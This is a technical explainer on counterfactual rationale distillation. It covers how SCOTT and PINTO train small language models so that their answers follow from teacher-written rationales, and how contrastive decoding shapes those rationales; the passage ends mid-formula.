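# Counterfactual rationale distillation: training small models to answer as their rationales say

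## Rationales, teachers and students

Counterfactual rationale distillation trains a small language model so that its answers follow from the explanations it writes. A much larger model supplies the training explanations, some arguing for the right answer and some for a wrong one, and the small model is trained to give whichever answer the explanation supports. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for question answering in *SCOTT* (Self-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Distillation).

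The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a large model a few worked examples, each with a question, intermediate steps in ordinary language and an answer, followed by a new question. The model then wrote similar steps before its own answer. In one example, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The steps say that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water, so it would float, and the answer is no. A rationale is free text of this kind that a model writes to justify an answer. Below, the rationale comes before the answer except where the order itself is under discussion.

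Among the models of 2022, this kind of prompting raised accuracy only once they reached around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote chains that were fluent but illogical, and scored lower than when they answered directly. Large models are also expensive to run. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates that serving one 175-billion-parameter model takes at least 350 gigabytes of memory. Researchers are therefore interested in getting small models to reason in the same way.

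### Distillation and its loss

In distillation, a large model, the teacher, produces training data for a small one, the student. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, applied this idea to rationales. They prompted a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to reason through each question in a labelled dataset, kept the rationales that ended in the gold answer (the one the dataset marks as correct), and fine-tuned much smaller models on them. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters reached 33% accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached 5% when prompted to think step by step.

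Ho and colleagues also warned that a rationale can pass their filter with a correct final answer but incorrect reasoning, especially in multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues instead showed the teacher the gold answer from the start and asked for a rationale to support it, called an answer-conditioned rationale, so no question drops out of the training set.

Either way, the student then learns to write the rationale followed by the answer. If *q* is the question and *t*₁, *t*₂, … are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the rationale and then the gold answer, the standard loss is

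$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

where *t*<sub>&lt;i</sub> stands for the tokens before the *i*-th. A token to which the student gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One at probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at probability 0.01 about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring the total down. By the chain rule of probability the sum splits in two, a step that *HEAL* (2026) makes explicit. With *r* for the rationale and *a*\* for the gold answer,

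$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(r \mid q) \;-\; \log P(a^* \mid q, r)$$

The first term trains the student to write the teacher's rationale, and the second trains it to give the gold answer given the question and the rationale.

This is still the usual recipe. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) defines the loss in the same way. In its experiments on mathematics benchmarks, distillation lowered the accuracy of recent students in most configurations, perhaps because those models could already reason well beforehand. The accuracy gains of 2022 and 2023 therefore do not carry over to every current student.

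### Where the rationale sits

A student can produce its rationale before the answer, after the answer, or as a separate task, and this choice determines whether the rationale can affect the answer.

If the student writes the rationale before the answer, the rationale can affect the answer. The student generates text from left to right and computes each token from the question and everything it has already written, so the rationale is part of its input when it reaches the answer. Wang and colleagues chose this order for that reason.

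If the student gives its answer before its rationale, the rationale cannot influence the answer. Wei and colleagues tried this order in their prompts, placing the reasoning after the answer in every worked example, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. The terminology can be confusing because *FRAME* (2022) calls a model "self-rationalizing" when it outputs the answer and then the rationale, whereas the *SCOTT* paper uses "self-rationalization" for the reverse order.

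The side-task arrangement trains the student to produce answers and rationales separately. Hsieh and colleagues put a marker in front of each question to request one or the other, and minimised the answer loss plus a weighted rationale loss. At test time the student answers without writing a rationale. Training on rationales may well have changed its parameters, and through them its answers, but the rationale it would write for a given question does not affect its answer to that question.

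That difference matters when reading accuracy figures. In *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared training schemes on T5, a family of small text-to-text models from Google. On yes/no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, training on answers alone gave 58.6% accuracy, and adding the rationale as a side task gave between 60.3% and 60.5%. They also trained students to write a rationale and then an answer, but took every prediction from the answer-only task. The students made all of these gains without a rationale in front of them when they answered, so better accuracy after training on rationales is no evidence that answers depend on the rationales.

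Putting the rationale before the answer lets the rationale influence the answer but does not ensure that it will. The student can reduce the second term of the loss, −log *P*(*a*\* | *q*, *r*), just as much by taking a reasoning shortcut, which means predicting the gold answer from cues in the question without using the rationale. Ordinary training data does not distinguish this shortcut from use of the rationale, because each question comes with one answer and a rationale meant to support it.

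Results from Ho and colleagues suggest that going straight from question to answer can be an attractive shortcut because it is sometimes more accurate. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, their 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 57% when it learned to write a rationale first and 76% when it learned answers alone. On StrategyQA, the scores were 55% and 65%.

Hiding the question would force a second model to answer from the rationale alone, but it also lowers accuracy. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested this with human-written rationales for CommonsenseQA. A T5 model that saw the rationale and the answer choices got 69% right, and one that also saw the question got 81%. People write rationales to complement a question, so the rationales lose much of their meaning without it. The question therefore stays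 in the input, and the model can still take the shortcut of answering from it and ignoring the rationale.

### Agreement, dependence, faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose two students are asked, "Would a candle stay lit on the Moon?" Both write, "A flame needs oxygen. The Moon has almost no air," and answer no. In each case the rationale and the answer agree, meaning that both point to the same conclusion, whatever caused the answer.

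If the question stays the same but the rationale is replaced with "A flame needs oxygen. The Moon has thick air, rich in oxygen," the first student switches to yes, while the second still answers no. Only the first shows dependence, meaning that changing the rationale while holding the question fixed changes the answer. The second student had learned to say no to questions about everyday objects on the Moon, and its original rationale was accurate but did not affect its answer. Conversely, a student that always gave the opposite of what its rationale supported would depend on the rationale completely but never agree with it.

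*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The two students' original rationales are identical, so they are equally plausible, and no reader could tell from them which student used its rationale. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility.

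For a student that writes its rationale before its answer, dependence of the answer on the rationale is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, a student might change its answer whenever the word "no" appears in the rationale and ignore everything else in it. Its answer would depend on the rationale, but the rationale would still misdescribe how the student reached that answer.

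Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when a design is claimed to be inherently interpretable, as rationale-first generation is, the claim should be tested before anyone relies on it. They recommend measuring faithfulness by degree, since strict faithfulness is probably out of reach. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same model. The main proxy in the *SCOTT* experiments is leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which measures how much a rationale helps a second model predict the first one's answer (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*).

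The "self-consistent" in the *SCOTT* acronym means something different from the better-known "self-consistency", a voting procedure named by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), at Google, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote compares the answers of many chains with one another, while *SCOTT* compares one rationale with the answer that follows it. A student that ignored every rationale and always answered no about the Moon would give unanimous votes but fail the *SCOTT* requirement. More recently, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extended the term to any required relation among a model's outputs, such as between its behaviour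 and its own description of that behaviour.

### The pilot count and the method

Researchers at the University of Southern California and Amazon wrote *SCOTT*. Peifeng Wang, the first author, was an intern at Amazon. They presented the paper in Toronto in July 2023 at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The main conference had 1,074 papers, and *SCOTT* won one of its 39 outstanding-paper awards.

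A check of 100 randomly chosen GPT-3 rationales motivated the work. The authors found that 42% added no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Amazon Science's *Teaching language models to reason consistently*, a plain-language account of the project, calls the first kind vacuous and the second irrelevant. With a sample of 100, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, but even at the low end, each fault would spoil more than a quarter of a training set. These figures describe GPT-3, whereas the teacher in the main experiments was GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The authors needed the probability of every token, so they used a model they could run themselves.

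A student trained on such rationales learns from examples in which the text and the answer have little to do with each other. Better rationales would not close the shortcut either, since the question would still be there to predict from. Wang and colleagues treated these as two faults and tested their remedies on four datasets:

- CommonsenseQA has five choices per question. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, collected 12,247 questions from crowd workers, one of which asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (at a waterfall).
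- StrategyQA takes yes or no. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, gathered 2,780 questions that leave their reasoning steps unstated, as the one in the title does.
- CREAK takes true or false. It has about 13,000 claims about 2,700 named entities, by the count in *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025); a true one from *CREAK* (2021) is that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick.
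- QASC has eight choices per question, and a solver must find separate facts and combine them with common sense.

In all four datasets, the question omits knowledge needed to answer it, which a rationale can supply. The test labels are not public, so each dataset's official development set served as the test set.

The method addresses each fault separately. To tie the teacher's rationales more closely to the answers they should support, it uses contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are more likely given the gold answer than given a wrong or empty one. The teacher also writes rationales for wrong answers. The student, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, trains on these counterfactual pairs together with factual pairs, whose rationales support the gold answer. Because the same question appears with different answers, the student cannot determine the answer from the question alone.

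## Why a student can ignore its own rationale, and the first training remedy

The second term of the distillation loss, −log *P*(*a*\* | *q*, *r*), rewards the student for giving the gold answer when it has both the question and the rationale. If the student already gives the gold answer a probability of 0.95 from the question alone, its loss is about 0.05, so using the rationale can lower it by at most 0.05. If the student can only guess among five choices, it gives the gold answer a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61, and a helpful rationale could remove nearly all of that. Training therefore encourages the student to use its rationale mainly on questions it cannot otherwise answer, and this incentive weakens as the student gets better at predicting from the question.

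*HEAL* is more optimistic about the same loss, arguing that it forces the student to imitate the teacher's steps instead of overfitting to the final answer. That is true of the first term, which covers writing the rationale, but the second term still allows the shortcut.

A student does not have to learn the shortcut of predicting the answer from the question alone. A rationale written for the gold answer often names that answer, and copying it may be easier to learn. Both methods give the same answer in training, but they can differ at test time, when the student writes its own rationale and may get it wrong. A student that learned to copy will then give the wrong answer its rationale supports, while one that learned the shortcut will still give the answer it predicts from the question.

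*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents these routes as two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and one around it. It counts reasoning as faithful only if the prompt affects the answer through the chain. It divides this requirement into three conditions: the chain must be enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), it must contain everything in the prompt that bears on the answer (completeness), and disturbing it must change the answer (necessity). Necessity is close to what dependence means in this report. Completeness is hard for commonsense rationales to meet because they rely on the question.

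### How much the question gives away

In *Shortcutted Commonsense* (2021), Branco, Branco and colleagues tested four commonsense datasets for misleading cues. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on each dataset, then fine-tuned it again with part of every input missing. High accuracy on incomplete inputs suggests the model is using cues the dataset's makers did not intend.

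Branco and colleagues found spurious cues in PIQA, where each item gives a practical goal and two possible ways of achieving it. With the goal hidden, the model still chose the right solution 73.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% with the full input and 50% by chance. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored close to the 20% expected from guessing when it saw only the answer choices (21.8%) or only the question (19.6%), and 73.8% when it saw both. The model also lost the smallest share of its accuracy on CommonsenseQA when they swapped words for near-synonyms to mislead it, 27% compared with 62% on PIQA. The paper is therefore weak evidence for spurious cues in CommonsenseQA, the dataset that most work on rationales uses.

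This does not show that the dataset is free of shortcuts, though. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that appear only when a model sees the whole input. They then looked for such patterns in SNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model that saw only the second sentence, plus some trivial patterns from the first, solved 15% of the examples that researchers had considered hard. In CommonsenseQA, a test that removes either the question or the choices would miss a telltale link between a word in the question and a word in the right choice.

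RoBERTa-Large reached 73.8% on CommonsenseQA without a rationale. It may have relied on real knowledge of the world or on spurious cues in the wording, but in either case a student that can answer this well has little need for its rationale.

### Rationales placed after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, asked why training on rationales makes students more accurate. Their teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, saw each question with its gold answer and wrote a rationale for it. They then fine-tuned three small open models on the answer alone, on the rationale followed by the answer, or on the answer followed by the rationale. In further runs they shuffled the words of every training rationale. The accuracies on CommonsenseQA, in per cent, were:

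| Training target | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

Putting the rationale after the answer worked best for all three students. It also worked best on the study's two other datasets: OpenBookQA, which has four-choice questions on elementary science, and QuaRel, which has two-choice questions about physical comparisons, such as which surface has more friction. Some of the margins are small, such as this order's lead with GPT-2 on OpenBookQA, which is 0.55 points, or about three of the 500 test questions.

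The best students in the table answer before they write a rationale, so their gains came from how training changed their parameters, as in the side-task arrangement. The rationale-first students may still have used their rationales, but their higher accuracy does not show that they did.

The worked examples in the teacher's prompt and the sample rationales in the paper all begin with a phrase like "The answer is C because". Even in the rationale-first condition, a student that learns this format names its choice before giving any reason and can then copy the letter into its final answer, so its reasoning comes after the decision in both conditions. This may be part of why these students beat the answer-only baseline, while the larger student of Ho and colleagues lost 19 points on the same dataset when it had to reason first.

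Shuffling the rationale hardly mattered when it came after the answer, so the students were not learning from its line of argument. To find which part of the rationale helped, Wadhwa and colleagues used a gradient-based method to pick the 15 tokens in each rationale, out of about 36 on average, that most influenced the answer. They then trained on the answer followed by those tokens. GPT-2 scored 71.3%, slightly more than with whole rationales. When they used the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer instead, it scored 63.8%, hardly better than with no rationale. The benefit seems to come from a few words that connect the question to the answer.

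When the rationale came before the answer, shuffling it reduced accuracy to between 19% and 35%, where guessing would give 20%. A student that went straight from question to answer should have stayed near 63%, so the drop may partly reflect reliance on the rationales, but some of it may come from students that never reached an answer. On QuaRel, Gemma-2B scored 20.5% where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that many of its outputs contained no valid answer. Similarly, when Wadhwa and colleagues masked much of each rationale, students often wrote mask tokens until they reached the length limit.

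The shuffling also took place in the training data, so each row of the table is for a different student. A test of dependence would instead change the rationale given to one trained student.

Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether a rationale helps only because it gives the model more computation before it answers. They trained GPT-2 to write a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the answer. Accuracy rose up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and fell. It never reached the accuracy achieved with real rationales, so the content of the rationales contributed something.

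### The teacher's reasoning or the teacher's style

Students now often learn from reasoning models, whose chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens and include checking and backtracking. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study what students learn from these chains.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter student on 4,618 correct mathematics solutions by the reasoning model QwQ. The student's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. The researchers then repeated the training with flawed data. Accuracy still reached 63.1% when the same number of solutions all ended in wrong answers, and 62.0% when 70% of the digits were replaced at random, which made the arithmetic nonsensical. But shuffling all the reasoning steps eliminated the gain (56.1%), and deleting two-thirds of them lowered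 accuracy to 53.5%, below the starting point.

The student evidently learned more than a style. Training on the solutions with two-thirds of the steps missing made it use words like "wait" and "but" 45 times as often as before, without making it more accurate. The improvement came from the way one step leads to another. Still, the student also improved when trained on solutions full of wrong numbers, so it was not learning much from the content of individual steps.

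Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether models reason longer on problems that take people longer to solve. For the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between chain length and human reaction time was 0.64. For six students distilled from it the correlation was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 of the same models without distillation. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the undistilled models, whatever the difficulty. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of the teacher's reasoning without its function. However, the students were more accurate, averaging 90.0% across the six tasks against 85.7% for the undistilled models, which complicates that conclusion. Matching human effort also doesn't show whether a model uses what its chain contains.

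However, students do carry over patterns from the teacher to problems they have never seen, and those patterns seem to help. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues took distilled students' solutions to new problems and computed each sentence's probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a clearly higher probability than the original student did. Such sentences appeared throughout the solutions, especially near the beginning, and were more common in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. Choosing training solutions with more of them raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice. But the early sentences often restate the problem or plan the solution, and a student could pick up that habit as a matter of style.

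*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) offers a smaller piece of evidence. The researchers gave 128 of the teacher's chains to both the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, and recorded which sentences received the most attention in each model. The two models agreed more after distillation than before. We would expect this if the student had inherited some of the teacher's way of reasoning, but the test did not check whether those sentences affected the student's answers.

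The most recent study found that students can learn a reasoning model's style without becoming more accurate. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained students of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with LoRA, which stores everything learned in fine-tuning as a small set of changes to the weights. They found a group of directions in these changes associated with hesitation words, a monologue format and long solutions. Removing these directions cut hesitation words to between 0.2% and 10% of their former rate and left short, complete solutions. In most settings, the distilled students were less accurate than the same models before distillation. The study used very small students and training problems that did not require long solutions, and larger students may well behave differently.

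A student can learn to write correct reasoning steps and still give the wrong answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained small students on program-generated reasoning steps known to be correct, then measured how often they wrote correct steps followed by a wrong answer. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this happened in up to 51.8% of cases on one question-answering dataset, 94.8% on a second and 5.5% on a third. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

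### PINTO: one rationale for every choice

A year before *SCOTT*, its first author led an attempt to train against the shortcut. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses a large model to write the rationales and a small one to read them and choose an answer. Only the small model is trained.

The large model is the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, later the teacher in *SCOTT*. Its prompt contains seven worked examples, the new question with all its choices, and one choice to argue for. GPT-NeoX writes a separate rationale for each choice, so a five-choice question gets five. The prompt doesn't indicate which choice is correct. A single rationale would often give away an answer, leaving the small model nothing to decide.

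The design assumes that a model will have difficulty producing accurate knowledge to support a wrong answer. One question in the paper is where you would put leftover cake. The rationale for "refrigerator" is that refrigerators store food, and the one for "oven" is that ovens bake cakes. Both are true, but only the first is a reason to put leftovers there.

The small model, T5-base, has 220 million parameters. For each choice *a*<sub>i</sub>, it takes the question *q*, the full list of choices *A* and the rationale *r*<sub>i</sub>, and computes the average log-probability of the tokens in that choice:

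$$s_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \log P(w_{ij} \mid q, A, r_i, w_{i1}, \dots, w_{i,j-1})$$

Here *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens in the choice and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the *j*-th of them. Averaging stops long choices from losing simply because they are long. The scores then become probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(a_i \mid q, A, R) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

where *R* is the whole set of rationales. If one choice scores −0.5 and the other four score −2.5, the first gets a probability of about 0.65.

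The standard training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}} = -\sum_i Q(a_i \mid q, A)\,\log P(a_i \mid q, A, R)$$

where the target *Q* is 1 for the gold answer and 0 for the rest. This is the same as −log *P* of the gold answer, so it leaves the shortcut open.

### Training on damaged rationales

Wang and colleagues closed off part of the shortcut with a second loss. In each training batch, they damaged the rationales by either masking or replacement, chosen at random. Masking blocks the model's attention to the entire rationale, which imitates a model that ignores its rationale. Replacement swaps 30% of the rationale's tokens for random ones from the vocabulary, which imitates a model that misreads it.

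For damaged rationales, the target is no longer certain. It mixes the original target with a uniform distribution *U*, a technique called label smoothing:

$$Q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,Q + \varepsilon\,U$$

With five choices, *U* is 0.2 for each. If *ε* is 0.5, a value picked here for illustration, the gold answer gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and each wrong answer gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The second loss compares the model's output on the damaged rationales, *R*′, with this softer target:

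$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{c-reg}} = -\sum_i Q'(a_i \mid q, A)\,\log P(a_i \mid q, A, R')$$

The total loss is the sum of the two. A model that ignores its rationales gives the same output for *R* and *R*′, so it cannot match both targets. Its best compromise in the example is a probability of 0.8 for the gold answer and 0.05 for each of the others, for a total loss of 1.56. A model that is certain of the gold answer when the rationales are intact and matches the softer target when they are damaged has a total loss of 1.23. The second loss therefore penalizes ignoring the rationale by 0.33 in this example.

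However, a model can avoid this penalty without following its rationales. It could answer from the question as before, check whether the rationales look like ordinary English, and lower its confidence if they do not. That strategy also reaches 1.23. Experiments are needed to test whether trained models do something like this.

### What PINTO achieved

The experiments compared accuracy and leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). Each entry below gives accuracy and then LAS, averaged over four runs:

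| Method | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 58.68 / – | 58.12 / – | 55.85 / – | 35.58 / – |
| Explain-first student | 51.97 / 11.30 | 50.20 / 1.29 | 48.90 / 13.76 | 33.34 / 31.82 |
| Predict-first student | 55.77 / 6.86 | 54.61 / −2.68 | 50.25 / 12.30 | 34.53 / 18.48 |
| Standard training | 59.48 / 18.75 | 57.11 / 1.50 | 56.65 / 17.03 | 37.50 / 37.91 |
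| Dropout Context | 59.64 / 20.40 | 51.45 / 0.62 | 57.55 / 18.76 | 35.37 / 37.54 |
| PINTO | 61.67 / 24.22 | 60.87 / 3.35 | 58.85 / 18.02 | 37.82 / 38.98 |

Standard training uses the same rationales as PINTO but only the first loss. Dropout Context also removes the question from some training inputs at random, so that the model has to answer from the rationale. PINTO has the highest accuracy on all four datasets and the highest LAS on all but OpenBookQA, where it scores 18.02 and Dropout Context scores 18.76.

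PINTO improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 2.2 points over standard training, well above the standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 across runs. The gain on QASC was only 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs. PINTO also scored highest in all five tests where a model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. When trained on CommonsenseQA and tested on OpenBookQA, for instance, it scored 34.9%, compared with 31.1% for standard training. Since both methods used the same kind of rationales, this suggests that PINTO relied less on cues specific to its training dataset.

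The LAS gain is less reliable. Wang and colleagues repeated the CommonsenseQA experiment with rationales from GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3. PINTO's lead in LAS over standard training was 5.5 points with GPT-NeoX but only 0.3 to 1.0 points with the other three, while its lead in accuracy stayed between 1.3 and 2.2 points throughout. When RoBERTa-Large replaced T5-base, the lead in LAS on CommonsenseQA disappeared: PINTO scored 29.36, standard training 29.50 and Dropout Context 30.13. Masking alone also gave a lower LAS than standard training on three of the four datasets, so most of the LAS gain seems to come from random replacement.

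The explain-first and predict-first students in the table are single T5-base models that learned to write rationales from GPT-NeoX's. On all four datasets, both are less accurate than the model with no rationales, perhaps because GPT-NeoX was itself a poor reasoner and got only 38% of CommonsenseQA right when prompted. The predict-first student is more accurate than the explain-first student on every dataset, in line with what Wadhwa and colleagues later found with other models.

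The predict-first student writes its rationale after its answer, so the rationale cannot affect the answer. Its rationales still have a LAS of 12.30 on OpenBookQA, close to the explain-first student's 13.76, and 18.48 on QASC. LAS can be positive even when the answer does not depend on the rationale, because a rationale written to fit an answer can help a second model guess that answer.

### Changing the rationale at test time

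Two further experiments come closer to measuring dependence, because they change the rationales given to a trained model. In one, Wang and colleagues replaced the generated rationales for CommonsenseQA with human-written ones. Accuracy generally rose for the models they compared, most of all for PINTO, so better rationales did change some answers.

The other was a stress test. For each test item, they kept the answer choices but swapped the question for a random one, and had GPT-NeoX write rationales for the mismatched item. They gave these rationales to the small model. A model that depends on its rationales should do worse. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by 2.62 points for PINTO, 2.06 for Dropout Context and 0.88 for standard training. On OpenBookQA, the drops were 1.55, 0.55 and 0.35.

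PINTO was the most sensitive of the three, as its designers had hoped, but its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 2.62 points, to about 59%, still level with the model that never had rationales. For most of the questions it got right, it apparently did not need a rationale written for that question. The test may somewhat understate its dependence on rationales, because a rationale for "refrigerator" may mention that refrigerators store food whatever the question is, and because accuracy does not reflect changes from one wrong answer to another.

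The small drop is less surprising given PINTO's training objective. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes training of this kind as penalising robustness to disturbed rationales. It treats a rationale as better evidence of how a model decided when targeted changes to the text reliably alter the answer. PINTO's second loss does not require the answer to change. In the example above, the target for a damaged rationale still gives the gold answer a probability of 0.6 and each rival 0.1, and the gold answer remains the most probable for any *ε* below 1. A model that matches the target exactly becomes less confident but gives the same answer as before.

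PINTO also trains the model to favour the gold answer, however persuasive GPT-NeoX's rationales for the wrong choices are. The model learns to be less confident when a rationale is garbled, but its training includes no case in which a coherent rationale for another answer should change its own answer. *SCOTT* adds such cases by pairing the rationale for a wrong answer with that wrong answer as the target.

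## How the teacher writes rationales: contrastive decoding

Wang and colleagues wanted rationales that supported the answers better than those in the pilot count, so they changed how the teacher, GPT-NeoX, chooses each token.

### Two passes through the same teacher

The teacher's prompt starts with worked examples, six for StrategyQA and CREAK and seven for CommonsenseQA and QASC in the released code. Each example gives a question, its gold answer and a rationale from a human annotator, in that order. In one, the question is whether hamsters provide food for any animals, the answer is yes, and the rationale is that hamsters are prey animals and prey animals are food for predators. The prompt ends with a new question and its gold answer, and the teacher continues the text with a rationale.

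The simplest way to get text from such a prompt is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step:

$$t_i = \arg\max_t \; \log P(t \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})$$

Here *p* is the set of worked examples, *q* the question, *a*\* the gold answer and *t*<sub>&lt;i</sub> the rationale so far. One StrategyQA question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the gold answer is no. With greedy decoding, the teacher wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit, and then that the person would not enjoy it. Words like "body" and "fruit" are fairly likely after a question about backs and strawberries, whatever the answer is.

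To find the tokens that are likely because of the answer, Wang and colleagues ran the teacher a second time on a copy of the prompt with a different answer, *a*′. They tried two versions. In one, *a*′ is an empty string, so the prompt has a gap where the answer should be. In the other, *a*′ is a wrong answer: the opposite one for yes/no and true/false questions, or a randomly chosen wrong option for multiple-choice questions. They then compared the two probabilities of each token and called the difference in their logarithms the plausibility growth:

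$$G(t \mid a^*) = \log P(t \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i}) - \log P(t \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})$$

A token that is equally likely under both answers has a growth of zero. If the teacher chose tokens by growth alone, it might produce words that fit the answer but not the sentence. The final rule therefore adds the growth to the ordinary log-probability:

$$t_i = \arg\max_t \; \big[\log P(t \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i}) + G(t \mid a^*)\big]$$

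The code adds the chosen token to both copies of the text, so both passes continue the same partial rationale and differ only in the answer above it. This probably weakens the contrast as the rationale gets longer. Once the text contains a strong reason for "no", even the pass with "yes" in its prompt may assign high probability to words that support "no". The rationale ends when a line break, which would start a new question, becomes either the most probable token under the gold answer or the token with the highest contrastive score, or after 128 tokens if neither happens.

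For the strawberry question, when the contrast was an empty answer, the teacher wrote that manual labour can cause back pain. When the contrast was "yes", it wrote that the body needs the spine for support and that someone with back pain could not pick strawberries. Both rationales are relevant to the answer, unlike the remark about fruit.

### A worked step

Substituting the definition of *G* into the rule gives a shorter form, leaving out everything the two passes have in common:

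$$\text{score}(t) = 2\log P(t \mid a^*) - \log P(t \mid a')$$

The released code instead computes log *P*(*t* | *a*\*) − 0.5 log *P*(*t* | *a*′). This is half the score above, so it ranks tokens in the same order. The ratio *P*(*t* | *a*\*)² / *P*(*t* | *a*′) also gives this order and is easier to work out by hand.

Suppose the teacher is choosing among three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

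| Token | Under the gold answer | Under the other answer | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Nonsense | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 10 | 2.30 |

Greedy decoding would choose A, the most probable token under the gold answer. The contrastive rule ranks B above A, as intended, because B is five times as likely under the gold answer as under the other one. But it ranks the nonsense token above both, even though the teacher gives that token a probability of only 0.001 under the gold answer, because its probability under the other answer is even smaller.

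### Where the rule comes from

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique for open-ended writing, such as continuing a news article or a story. It subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's, for example using versions of Meta's OPT with 125 million and 13 billion parameters. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so the subtraction makes such text less likely. Human judges preferred the results for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the more probable tokens.

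*SCOTT* uses one model for both roles and varies the answer in the prompt instead of the model's size. Wang and colleagues treat the teacher without the right answer as a stand-in for a hallucinating teacher, whose tendencies the contrast should remove. Li and colleagues had already pointed out that one model can play both roles if it is given less of the context in one of them. They note that this is equivalent to an older method for dialogue systems, which looks for replies that share as much information as possible with the prompt. The empty-answer version of *SCOTT* closely resembles this special case, since its second pass differs only in lacking the answer.

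The rule also has the same form as classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that makes pictures match their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. For a condition *c*, such as an instruction, they computed

$$\log \hat P(t \mid c) = \log P(t) + \gamma\,\big[\log P(t \mid c) - \log P(t)\big]$$

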